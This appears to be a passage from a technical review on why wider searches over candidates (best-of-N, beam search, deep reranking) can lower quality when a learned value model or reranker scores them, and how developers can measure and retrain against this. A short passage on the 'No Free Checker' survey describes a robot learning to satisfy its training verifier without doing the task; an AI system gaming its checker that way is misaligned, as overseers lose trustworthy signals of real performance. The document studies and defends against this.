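The first adapter was trained only on general tasks, such as classifying topics and sentiment, and not on retrieval. The second was also trained on 4,000 web search queries, each with one relevant passage and 7 to 19 similar but irrelevant passages. The third started from the second and was trained further on 450 longer lists of 20 to 80 passages. Metinov and Arziev compared all three adapters with BGE, the same cross-encoder that Jacob and colleagues tested, on 100 SciFact queries with candidates from BM25. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages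 are nearer the top of the first ten.

| Passages scored | No retrieval training | Trained on 8–20 passages | Further training on 20–80 | BGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.653 | – | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.674 | 0.624 |
| 50 | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.642 |
| 100 | 0.584 | 0.682 | 0.697 | 0.637 |
| 200 | – | – | 0.717 | 0.659 |

The adapter trained on at most 20 passages was still improving at 100, five times that number, while the one without retrieval training peaked at 20. Using more passages than in training was therefore not enough to cause a decline here. The third adapter also had more training in total, so the table doesn't show that longer training lists are better.

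There are no significance tests for these figures. For comparisons on about 300 queries, Metinov and Arziev advise caution with differences below 0.02, which corresponds to roughly 0.035 on 100 queries. The first adapter's loss of 0.078 between 20 and 100 passages is well above that threshold, but the second adapter's gain of 0.029 between 10 and 100 is below it. BGE didn't decline either. This agrees with the earlier study, where its recall on SciFact with BM25 rose from 80.3 to 83.7 percent at 100 documents and stayed there up to 5,000.

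In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained RubricRanker, an 8-billion-parameter reranker for research agents, to read a list of 10 to 40 documents and return a useful subset. They tested it with 10 to 50 documents, and its performance declined beyond 30 or 40. They suggest two possible reasons. The first 30 or so documents may already include most of the relevant ones, and the model may find a longer input harder to use. The first reason can explain why adding documents stops helping, but for performance to fall, the model must also choose worse. Since the decline began within the range of list lengths used in training, or at its edge, unfamiliar length is unlikely to be the main cause.

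### Which causes the studies can rule out

Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, compared lists of 50 and 100 documents per query on all 300 SciFact test queries. An embedding model retrieved the documents, and two commercial services, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, estimated the probability that each document was relevant. The longer lists contained more of the known relevant documents and roughly doubled the cost of scoring, but the final rankings changed little. For both services, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the change in both quality measures included zero.

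Going from 50 to 100 documents is a mild test of breadth. If the errors were Gaussian, it would raise the expected largest error only from about 2.25 to 2.5 standard deviations. At 5,000 documents, the figure would be about 3.7. Tatar and Şener point out that the result doesn't show that the two depths are equivalent.

Five causes could make a reranker's measured quality stall or fall as the list grows: input shift, the selection effect, long inputs, a retriever that leaves few relevant documents to find, and missing labels. Which of these can be ruled out varies by study.

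| Study | Result with more documents | Causes it can largely exclude | Causes it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob and colleagues, cross-encoders | Usually fell at large depths | Long inputs; on the academic datasets, too few relevant documents left to find | Input shift, selection effect, some missing labels |
| Metinov and Arziev, adapter without retrieval training | Fell beyond 20 | Missing labels, too few relevant documents left to find | Input shift, selection effect, long inputs |
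| Liu and colleagues | Fell beyond 30 or 40 | Missing document labels | The other four |
| Tatar and Şener | No clear change | Long inputs | The other four |

Cross-encoders and the two commercial services score each document separately, so a longer list doesn't lengthen their input. In the academic datasets of Jacob and colleagues, a perfect reranker with the OpenAI retriever would have raised average recall from 72.4 percent at 100 documents to 89.6 percent at 5,000, so the longer lists did contain more relevant documents. Liu and colleagues use benchmarks that grade the final answers, which avoids the problem of missing document labels.

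In the Glance experiment, all the adapters scored the same passages against the same labels, so missing labels or a lack of relevant passages should have hurt the trained adapters' results too. Input length is harder to rule out as a cause. The trained adapters worked with 100 passages, so the underlying model can handle an input that long, but the length may still have caused the adapter without retrieval training to fail. Each added passage also lengthens the input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar passages from that of an unfamiliar input length.

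Input shift and the selection effect are the hardest causes to tell apart. A longer list adds mostly non-relevant documents, which can lower quality even if all scores are equally noisy. But with equal noise, a document about exercise would need a much larger error than a near miss to reach the top. The phantom hits therefore suggest input shift, in which the reranker makes larger errors on unrelated documents.

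Another of Tatar and Şener's tests seems to point the other way. They built lists of 100 documents that contained every known relevant document and filled the rest with random ones. Jev scored 0.979 out of 1 on these lists and OpenAI Decisions 0.946, so both services rarely ranked random documents too high. But a list of 100 is too short to reveal rare errors. If a reranker badly overrated one unrelated document in a thousand, most such lists would contain none, while a list of 5,000 would contain about five, enough to fill half of the top ten. None of these studies compared the same reranker's errors on near misses and on documents from far down the list, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

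## Measuring the failure before deployment

A developer who has candidates of known true quality can make that comparison and can also find out how wide the search can safely be. For best-of-N, the developer first records the value model's training breadth and generator, then draws a labelled pool of candidates at least as large as the planned breadth. The developer next computes the breadth curve and an uncertainty interval for any downturn, then chooses a breadth limit using half of the problems and checks it on the other half.

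### The training record and the labelled pool

The record should cover the number of candidates per problem in training, the generator and its sampling settings, and the exact format of the value model's input. Changing the generator alone can make a wide search fail, so a limit measured with one generator may be wrong for another. Gui and colleagues tested a reward model called Eurus on Python programming problems with 32 candidate programs each. When Llama 3 8B wrote the candidates, the four that Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than the average candidate. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 13 points less often than average, and widening the search from its best setting to all 32 candidates lowered accuracy by 18 points.

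The developer builds the pool by having the deployed generator write K candidates for each of several hundred problems, where K should be at least the planned search breadth. The developer then labels each candidate by an independent standard, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. With 500 problems and 256 candidates each, this takes 128,000 labels, which is practical only if a program can check the answers.

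When people do the labelling, most of the labels can go to the highest-scored candidates for each problem. If the pool has 1,024 candidates per problem and the planned breadth is 256, a random draw of 256 will include at least one of the 16 highest-scored candidates about 99 percent of the time. Labelling those 16 is therefore nearly enough to determine the quality at that breadth. Quality at smaller breadths also depends on lower-scored candidates, but labelling a random sample of those is enough.

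This method assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one generator, so every set of N candidates is equally likely. In beam search, the candidates depend on earlier scores, so the developer has to run the search at each breadth and label its output. A reranker that scores 100 documents always gets the retriever's top 100 rather than a random 100, so the developer measures its breadth curve by cutting the retrieved list at different depths.

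### Computing the breadth curve

One pool gives the quality of best-of-N at every breadth up to K, without repeated runs of the search. Sort the K candidates for a problem from lowest to highest score, and let $c_{(j)}$ be the true quality of the candidate at rank j, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The expected quality of the best-scored of N candidates, drawn at random from the pool, is

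$$\hat f(N) = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{N}}\sum_{j=N}^{K} c_{(j)}\binom{j-1}{N-1}.$$

The candidate at rank j wins if the draw includes it and the other N − 1 candidates all come from the j − 1 candidates ranked below it. The binomial coefficient inside the sum counts the draws in which this happens, and the denominator in front counts all possible draws. Averaging $\hat f(N)$ over the problems gives the breadth curve.

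For example, six candidates ordered from lowest to highest score might have correctness 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. For N = 2 there are 15 possible pairs. The candidate at rank 3 has the higher score in two of them, the one at rank 4 in three and the one at rank 5 in four, so the higher-scoring candidate is correct in 9 of the 15 pairs.

| N | Draws with a correct winner | Quality of the choice | Coverage |
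| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The best breadth is 2. Beyond that, the draw is increasingly likely to include the incorrect candidate that outscores all the others. Coverage keeps rising to 1, so someone who measured only coverage would choose the worst setting.

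If the search breaks ties between scores at random, the developer should assign each tied candidate the average quality of its group. Otherwise, a sorting program that leaves tied candidates in their original order can favour whichever came first. In the example, a tie between the top two candidates would raise the quality at N = 6 from 0 to 0.50.

The binomial coefficients become very large for big pools, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which applies the same weights to 256 samples per prompt, computes them using logarithms of the gamma function. It also applies the weights to the scores themselves, replacing $c_{(j)}$ in the formula to get the winner's expected score. If scores and true quality are on the same scale, subtracting the true quality from this expected score gives the average overestimate at each breadth.

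A curve averaged over many problems can also hide differences between them. If quality peaks early on easy problems and late on hard ones, the average may have two peaks, and a developer who stops at the first decline would set the limit too low. In that case, Gui and colleagues recommend looking at groups of problems separately.

### Intervals and a held-out check

Suppose the curve peaks at N = 16 and is two points lower at N = 256. Before acting on this, the developer needs to know whether two points could be chance. All the candidates for a problem share its difficulty, so 256 of them carry much less information than 256 independent observations. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, therefore treat a whole problem with its entire pool as one observation. In this case, the developer computes the difference in quality between the two breadths for each problem, and the 95 percent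 interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and T the number of problems. An interval that treated all 128,000 candidates as independent could be up to 16 times too narrow.

Even this interval is too narrow if the developer chose N = 16 after seeing the curve, because noise gives even a truly flat curve a highest point. Gui and colleagues correct for the choice with a bootstrap. They resample whole problems 2,000 times and record the largest standardised deviation in each resample across all the breadths they might have picked. They then use the 95th percentile of these maxima in place of 1.96. On 500 problems, their intervals extended about 1 to 3 points either side of the estimate, so a test of that size will miss small declines.

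The chosen limit also needs a check on new problems, because the breadth with the highest measured quality is probably ahead partly by luck, just as the highest-scoring candidate is. The developer can split the problems into two halves, choose the limit on one, and measure its gain over the planned breadth on the other. Swapping the halves gives a second estimate. If the interval around the gain includes zero, the test gives no clear evidence that the limit improves quality, though if the curve is flat, saving computation is still a good reason to use the limit.

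### Why average ranking accuracy can miss the fault

Developers often judge a value model by its rank accuracy, which is how often it scores a correct candidate above an incorrect one for the same problem. In the six-candidate example, the model does this for six of the nine pairs, or 67 percent. That is better than guessing, yet best-of-6 always returns a wrong answer. If a pool has 1,000 candidates, half of them correct, and the model ranks them perfectly except for giving one incorrect candidate the top score, its rank accuracy is 99.8 percent. A search over the whole pool still returns that incorrect candidate every time.

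Statistics that combine different problems can mislead further. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the response with the highest score achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. The chosen response was the best of the four 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick.

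Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. A judge can correlate well with the reference scores by recognising that all the responses to a difficult prompt are weak, but this doesn't help it choose among them. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

Ties made selection harder still. GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two responses was better, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of the responses apart, but its coarse scores had lost the distinction. (Some of the pairs were deliberately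 easy, which raises both shares.)

Top-tail excess measures the part of the ranking that a wide search uses. For P problems with K candidates each, it compares the top m candidates with the whole pool:

$$E_m = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=K-m+1}^{K} c_{i,(j)} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} c_{i,(j)}\right).$$

A negative value means that the highest-scored candidates are worse than a random pick. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of the ranking, so m should be near K/N, where N is the search breadth of interest. For example, with 32 candidates, m = 4 corresponds to a breadth of about 8.

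A positive excess doesn't rule out a decline in quality, because it compares the top candidates with the average and not with the candidates just below them. In the six-candidate example, the excess is −0.50 for the top candidate alone, zero for the top two and +0.17 for the top three, even though quality falls from N = 2 on. The excess is useful as a quick warning, but the breadth curve is a better basis for the decision.

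### Why no pool certifies a larger breadth

Suppose two value models rank candidates identically except within the top fraction δ of scores, where one of them is badly wrong. Their searches can return different candidates only if at least one of the N draws falls in that fraction, which has probability

$$1-(1-\delta)^N.$$

A fault in the top 0.1 percent of scores can affect at most 1 percent of choices at N = 10 but up to 63 percent at N = 1,000, so a test at N = 10 would almost certainly miss it.

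Adding more problems with the same pool size doesn't solve this. With 32 candidates per problem, in about 3 percent of problems the top-scored candidate is among the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of what the generator could write. The developer can't tell which problems these are, because the top candidate ranks first of 32 in every problem. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any pool size and margin of error, two value models can have breadth curves that agree within that margin up to that pool size, even though one of the models loses all the benefit of selection at larger sizes.

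A developer should not assume that accuracy will keep rising beyond K, the number of solutions sampled per problem in the test. The accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K verifier did not fall until search went beyond about 400 solutions per problem, so a test with 100 would have shown only improvement.

### Results with real reward models

In the more controlled of two experiments on real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer both with and without the question. With the question, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model and dataset, had a downturn distinguishable from chance. Without it, only Tulu 3 8B on MATH-500 clearly failed.

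They then tried two more input formats to find the cause. One replaced the question with a short note that it was missing, and the other replaced it with a question from a different problem. The answers were the same throughout. The excess and the drop are in percentage points, with the 95 percent interval in brackets.

| Input to Tulu 3 8B | Rank accuracy | Excess in the top 1% | Best N | Drop from the best N to 256 |
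| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 0.74 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 0.58 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Note in place of the question | 0.70 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 0.61 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The missing question can't be the whole explanation, since the model performed well when a note replaced the question. The answer-only format also gave Tulu the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, which may have been unlike anything in its training. A developer who changes how a system formats the value model's input should therefore measure the breadth curve again, even if the candidates are the same.

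The larger experiment used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Thirteen reward models scored the responses on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, which gave 65 pairs of task and reward model. The top four responses were worse than average in six pairs, all in programming.

In four of these six pairs, accuracy was highest with a single random program, so any search made results worse. With two reward models, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, accuracy fell about 17 points between one program and 32. In the other two pairs, accuracy peaked at N = 2. The incorrect programs ranked near the top were longer than other incorrect programs, more likely to run without syntax errors and more likely to include documentation. These features may have misled the reward models, though the comparison can't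 show that they did.

Gui and colleagues then ran a held-out check. If the top-four excess was negative on one half of the prompts, they chose the best limit on that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept all 32 candidates. In the six pairs with a negative excess, this raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 9.2 points (interval 5.2 to 13.8). The average gain across all 65 pairs was only 0.85 points, and nearly all of it came from those six. A softer selection rule did about as well.

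Top-tail excess predicted where a limit would help, but rank accuracy did so about as well. Nine of the 130 halves had a limit that gave a clear gain on the other half. When one of these nine was paired at random with one of the other 121, the excess correctly identified which was which 98 percent of the time and rank accuracy did so 97 percent of the time, a difference well within chance. The six reward models with a negative excess had rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54 on programming, so checking rank accuracy would already have raised suspicion about them. The spread of the scores, which requires no labels, was not a useful predictor.

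A wide search can therefore fail even when rank accuracy is high, but on this evidence such cases are uncommon. The labelled pool is more useful in practice because it also shows the breadth at which the search starts to fail, which rank accuracy does not.

### Telling input shift from the selection effect

After finding a real decline, a developer can use three comparisons to narrow down its cause, which determines whether new training examples are likely to help.

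One way to separate the effects of selection from those of input shift is to hold the pool fixed and vary only N, as the breadth curve for best-of-N already does. Random subsets of one pool contain the same mix of candidates on average, so a decline must come from stronger selection among them. If a value model ranks a fixed pool of ordinary solutions well at N = 256 but beam search with 256 candidates per step gets worse, the likely causes are the unusual candidates that the beam reaches or its selection rule. A decline on a fixed pool doesn't rule out input shift, though. The pool was fixed in the MATH-500 test, and the unfamiliar input format was still the most likely cause.

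A more direct test compares the value model's errors on training-like candidates with its errors on candidates the search reaches, at equal scores. Suppose the search's winners have an average score of 0.9 but only 60 percent are correct, while ordinary samples from the generator have an average score of 0.5 and 50 percent are correct. Choosing by score favours overrated candidates, so the winners' scores would exceed their accuracy in this way even without any input shift.

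The developer should instead look at ordinary samples that also scored about 0.9. If 60 percent of these are correct, the selection effect is enough to explain the overestimate. If 80 percent are, the search is reaching candidates that are correct less often than ordinary samples with the same score, which indicates input shift. Both groups should come from the same problems, or at least equally difficult ones, because ordinary samples with high scores come mostly from easy problems.

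Rerankers need a slightly different comparison. Relevant documents are rarer far down the retrieved list, and this alone lowers the share of relevant documents at any given score. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring how often non-relevant documents outscore a typical relevant one. If non-relevant documents from around rank 3,000 do so as often as near misses from the top 100, the reranker must be making larger errors on the deeper documents, because they have less in common with the query and should have scored lower.

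The remaining comparison is to have an independent judge rescore the winners. This is especially useful when the value model is a language model whose score for the same candidate varies from call to call. Shah and Li simulated a search over eight candidates whose true values lay between 0.2 and 0.8, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to the scores. When the scores used to select the winner were also used to evaluate it, the typical error was 0.83, more than the range of true values.

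Their method, Holdout, uses separate scores for selection and evaluation. If each candidate has three scores, the developer picks a winner by the average of the first two and records its third score. The developer then repeats this, leaving out each of the other two scores in turn, and averages the three results. This gives an estimate for a search that selects by two scores, not three. Shah and Li prove that no calculation on the same three scores can give an unbiased estimate for a search that selects by all of them, but that one fresh score for the winner is enough. In the simulation with eight scores per candidate, a rotating split of this kind reduced the typical error to 0.14 for a search that selects by a single score.

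The method works only if repeated scores are independent. In another simulation, where two scores of the same candidate had a correlation of 0.4, the held-out scores still overstated the winners by 0.18. All these tests used artificial scores, so it is an open question how independent a real judge's scores are. Scoring in separate sessions and randomizing the order of calls may reveal a shared error.

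Scoring the winners again with the same judge removes random error but not consistent error. If the winners' selecting scores average 0.90, their fresh scores 0.80 and their true quality 0.65, then 0.10 of the overestimate is random variation between calls. The other 0.15 is consistent error, which may come from the selection effect across candidates, input shift or both. Rescoring is pointless with a value model that always gives the same candidate the same score, because its error has no random part.

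### Testing a value model under optimisation

Measuring true quality on every candidate is sometimes impractical, as with robots, where it can require a physical trial. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot behaviour and proposes a test for this situation. At several points while a robot is being trained to score well with one verifier, a panel of other verifiers not used in training rescores the recorded attempts that the training verifier accepted. The share that the panel rejects shows how far the robot has learned to satisfy the training verifier without doing the task.

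A second measure compares the gains from the start to the end of training:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

The ratio is the improvement measured by the panel divided by the improvement measured by the training verifier. If the training verifier's score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while the panel's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio is 0.25, meaning the panel's gain is a quarter of the training verifier's. A negative ratio means that the robot's training score rose while its panel score fell. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains along with the ratio, which becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small.

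The same ratio can be calculated for search breadth by comparing scores at N = 1 and at the planned breadth, instead of at the start and end of training. In Khattar and colleagues' frying-pan task, the faulty verifier's score rose between 5 and 75 candidates while the accurate simulator's score fell slightly, so the ratio is just below zero.

The panel's scores are only a substitute for true quality. If its members learned from similar data, they may share the verifier's mistakes and confirm gains that aren't real, so people should still label a sample of the winners. The survey also recommends measuring the verifier's error separately on attempts from the start and end of training, and deliberately searching for failures it accepts. Error rates from one kind of recording may not hold for another. In GE-Sim 2.0, a system the survey covers, the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight points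 between real video and video generated by a model of the robot's surroundings.

Robotics researchers have not yet tested a learned verifier under optimisation, according to Wan and colleagues. The agreement rates they collected all come from attempts not optimised against the verifier, so the rates probably overstate its reliability in a search.

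## Training the value model at the deployed breadth

If the measurements point to input shift, the direct remedy is to train the value model on candidates from the deployed search. The developer runs the search at its deployed breadth, records which candidates it scores and which it chooses, labels them by an independent standard, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. The developer then repeats the cycle, because the retrained model's scores may lead the search to candidates it had not reached before.

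The number of training rounds needed depends on whether the value model influences which candidates appear. Best-of-N generates candidates without the value model, so one large random sample of labelled solutions covers them about as well as several rounds would. In beam search, the value model helps determine the candidates, so every retraining changes the next set.

### Why one round is often not enough

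The standard method for this kind of loop is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It trains a program to imitate an expert, such as a human driver. If the program is trained only to predict the expert's actions in recordings, one mistake can put it in a situation that the expert never got into, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

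Suppose the program errs in 1 percent of the expert's situations and a task takes 20 steps. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it makes 0.2 mistakes per task on average. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 2. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

DAgger runs the program and has an expert label each situation the program reaches with the action it should have taken. It adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the program on everything collected so far, and repeats. In a kart-racing game, training on more of a human driver's laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

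Early rounds can produce repetitive data. In Super Mario Bros., the first programs often got stuck against an obstacle and generated many examples of the same situation. Letting the expert take some actions in early rounds raised the average distance travelled slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, in stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that this made the data more varied. A search with a poor value model may likewise return thousands of candidates with the same flaw, so it makes sense to remove near-duplicates and keep some ordinary samples.

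Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the trained programs has an error in the situations it brings about itself that is close to the error of the best single program for all the collected data. This guarantee is weak if no program of the chosen type can fit all of that data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

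For a value model, the labels correspond to the expert, and the model and its search together correspond to the program. The analogy isn't exact, because a low average error on the searched candidates doesn't guarantee that the top-scored one is good. *Learning Beam Search Policies via Imitation Learning* (2018) proves guarantees of the same type for models that use beam search in both training and deployment. *An Empirical Investigation of Beam-Aware Training in Supertagging* (2020) lists other uses of training with beam search, in parsing and speech recognition.

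Another result supports keeping the data from every round. Ross and colleagues also tested a method that completely replaces the program each round with one trained only on the latest data. It was unstable in Super Mario Bros., though it did about as well as DAgger at reading handwritten words, where only the previously predicted letter affected the next input.

### Beam searches trained and deployed at different widths

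Daumé and Marcu (2005), in *Learning as Search Optimization*, directly tested matching the search breadth in training to the breadth at deployment. They trained a model to label the words of a sentence with their parts of speech and group them into phrases, using beam search both during and after training. Whenever the beam contained no correct partial labelling, they adjusted the model to favour the correct one over those in the beam, then restarted the search from the correct one.

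They trained the model at each of five beam widths and tested each version at all five. The table gives the F-score for phrases, a combination of precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The original table's caption conflicts with the worked examples in the text about which axis is the training width, so the first two rows show both readings.

| | Deployed at width 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
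| Trained at width 1, by the caption | 93.9 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Trained at width 1, by the worked examples | 93.9 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Trained at the deployed width | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

On either reading, a model trained at width 1 got steadily worse as the deployed search widened, losing 3.0 or 5.5 points by width 50. Matched training removed this loss, which was its main benefit here, since it gained only about half a point over a search at width 1.

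A likely reason for the decline is that training at width 1 only compares different next labels after the same correct beginning. A wider beam also has to compare partial labellings with different beginnings, which the model was not trained to do.

Training at a greater width than the one used at deployment also hurt performance. A model trained at width 50 and deployed at width 1 scored 88.4 or 90.9, depending on how the reported results are read. During most of its training, the correct labelling only had to stay among the top 50, but at width 1 it must rank first at every step. A developer who narrows a search to save money should therefore measure its quality again.

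When the training and deployment widths were both at least 5, every combination scored between 94.1 and 94.5, so matching them exactly mattered little. Daumé and Marcu believe, but have not proved, that the widths can safely differ when the beam is wide enough that search mistakes do no more harm than the model's other errors. The scores come from one small task and a simple linear model, so the threshold of 5 may not apply elsewhere.

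Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, brought the idea to neural networks that write text. Their training penalises the network whenever the correct partial output is in danger of dropping out of a beam of width K. The loss is

$$L = \sum_t \Delta_t\left[1 - s(\text{correct}_t) + s(K\text{th}_t)\right],$$

where the two scores at step t belong to the correct partial output and to the one ranked Kth in the beam. The weight $\Delta_t$ is zero if the correct output leads by at least 1, and can otherwise be larger for worse mistakes. With scores of 3.2 and 2.8, for example, the bracket is 0.6. At the last step, the correct output has to beat the highest-ranked wrong one, because the search will return only one.

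The deployed width K is thus part of the training objective, which makes training take up to about K times as long. The method did better than ordinary training in word ordering, parsing and translation. But it also replaced word probabilities with scores for whole sequences, so matching training to the deployed search may not explain all of the gain.

### Which searched candidates to label

In these language tasks, the training data already contains the correct output, so labelling each partial output takes little extra computation. Labels for a math verifier take more. Suppose a beam search scores 64 partial solutions at each of 10 steps, and each label takes 16 completions by the generator. Labelling everything the search scores on 1,000 problems takes about 10 million completions.

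Labelling only the path that the search finally chose would take 160,000. These labels reveal candidates that the value model overrated and the search chose, but they miss good candidates that the model underrated and the search dropped. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, most failed searches had dropped at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, so this approach misses many useful examples.

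A developer who collects high-scored errors for training also has to include correct candidates with similar scores, because collecting only the errors distorts the training data. If 80 of 100 candidates with a score near 0.9 are correct and the developer adds only the 20 wrong ones, the value model learns that such candidates are usually bad.

A compromise is to label all the candidates that the search kept and a random sample of those it dropped. If the search keeps 8 of 64, the developer can label those 8 and a random 8 of the other 56, giving each of the sampled candidates seven times the weight in training. This takes 16 labels per step instead of 64, and the weighted data still represents all the candidates that the search scored.

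Daumé and Marcu compared three rules for correcting a model during training, using a beam of width 10. The model scored 94.4 when they corrected it every time the right labelling dropped out of the beam, 93.1 when they moved on to the next sentence after the first such error, and 92.5 when they corrected it only after a complete search. Learning from errors throughout the search therefore seems better than learning from its final choice. The 94.4 came from a version that also requires a safety margin between right and wrong candidates, which the other two rules may not have used. Without the margin, that version scored 93.5. Wiseman and Rush also found that stopping at the first error worked poorly.

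Game programs can learn from the whole searched tree without outside labels. TreeStrap, a method used in the chess program Meep, adjusts the score of each position in the tree towards the value returned by the search below it. One search produces many training examples, including positions after moves the program would never play. But these labels are only as accurate as the scores at the leaves, so if the value model overrates a whole class of positions, the labels may repeat the error until some games reach a real result.

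### Game agents trained with tree search

Hallak and colleagues, whose pre-trained Atari agents often played worse with tree search, also trained new agents that chose their actions with a full tree search of fixed depth throughout training. They used DQN, an older and simpler learning method than the one used for the pre-trained agents. Each agent trained for two days on the same hardware. The last column gives published scores for DQN without search after a similar amount of training.

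| Game | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | No search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 | 1,664 |
| Breakout | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 | 377 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 | 2,398 |
| Space Invaders | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 | 1,132 |
| Video Pinball | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 | 163,720 |

Scores mostly rose with depth, but Breakout dipped at depth 3 and Video Pinball at depth 4, so Hallak and colleagues overstate the trend when they call it monotonic. The deeper agents did well even though their slower searches probably left them with fewer training steps in two days.

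These results show that deep search and a learned value model can work well together, but not that matching the training and deployment depths was the reason. A deeper search also relies more on the emulator's exact rewards, which could raise scores by itself. Hallak and colleagues state that training with search avoids the input shift that harmed their earlier agents, but testing that claim would require training at one depth and deploying at another. Running each of the four agents at all four depths, as Daumé and Marcu did with beam widths, would show how much of the gain depends on matching the depths.

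### Which negatives a reranker needs

A deployed reranker receives a long list of documents from the search, and the developer has to choose which non-relevant documents, or negatives, to train it on. Besides near misses, the negatives can include random documents and documents from deep in the list, which teach the reranker to reject unrelated text.

Sampling random documents is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If a reranker badly overrates one unrelated document in a thousand, a training group with seven random documents contains such a document only 0.7 percent of the time. Reranking a long list with the current model brings these documents to the top, where the developer can collect them and add them to the training data, as in the earlier loop.

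The top of the list also contains relevant documents that nobody has labelled, and training on them as negatives can do serious harm. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (Morand, Vast and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods under controlled conditions and, with three base models, also varied where the negatives came from. One objective, which compared each relevant passage with seven negatives at a time, gave the best results in this comparison when the negatives came from the retriever's top 500, but the worst results in every evaluation when they came from the top 50.

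Morand and colleagues blame unlabelled relevant passages, which should be more common in the top 50. Suppose five of the top 50 passages are relevant but unlabelled, and so are five of the next 450. Seven random negatives would include at least one of these passages 55 percent of the time when drawn from the top 50 and 13 percent of the time when drawn from the top 500.

The objective also makes each such mistake damaging, because it pushes every negative's score down in proportion to the exponential of that score. If an unlabelled relevant passage scores 5 and an ordinary negative scores 0, the objective pushes the relevant passage's score down about 148 times as hard.

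This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the smaller pool was also less varied and the experiment excluded queries whose labelled relevant passage was not in the top 50. The practical advice is still sound. A person or a strong independent judge should check documents that the reranker ranks highly before they become negatives, and any relevant ones should become positive examples.

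Good negatives also helped a simpler objective, which stops penalizing the model once the relevant passage outscores a negative by a fixed margin. One of the base models, trained with this objective on negatives from the top 500, scored 0.56 on unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.53 for two methods that copy a large language model's rankings. The researchers conclude that the quality of the negatives matters at least as much as the objective.

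The study's evidence on list depth is weaker. On two web-search test sets, reranking 1,000 passages instead of 100 lowered the scores. A reranker trained on negatives from the top 500 lost 0.6 and 0.1 points out of 100, while one trained on rankings of the top 50 lost 0.4 and 0.7. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that a deeper training pool protects a reranker against this loss, and the study did not test random negatives.

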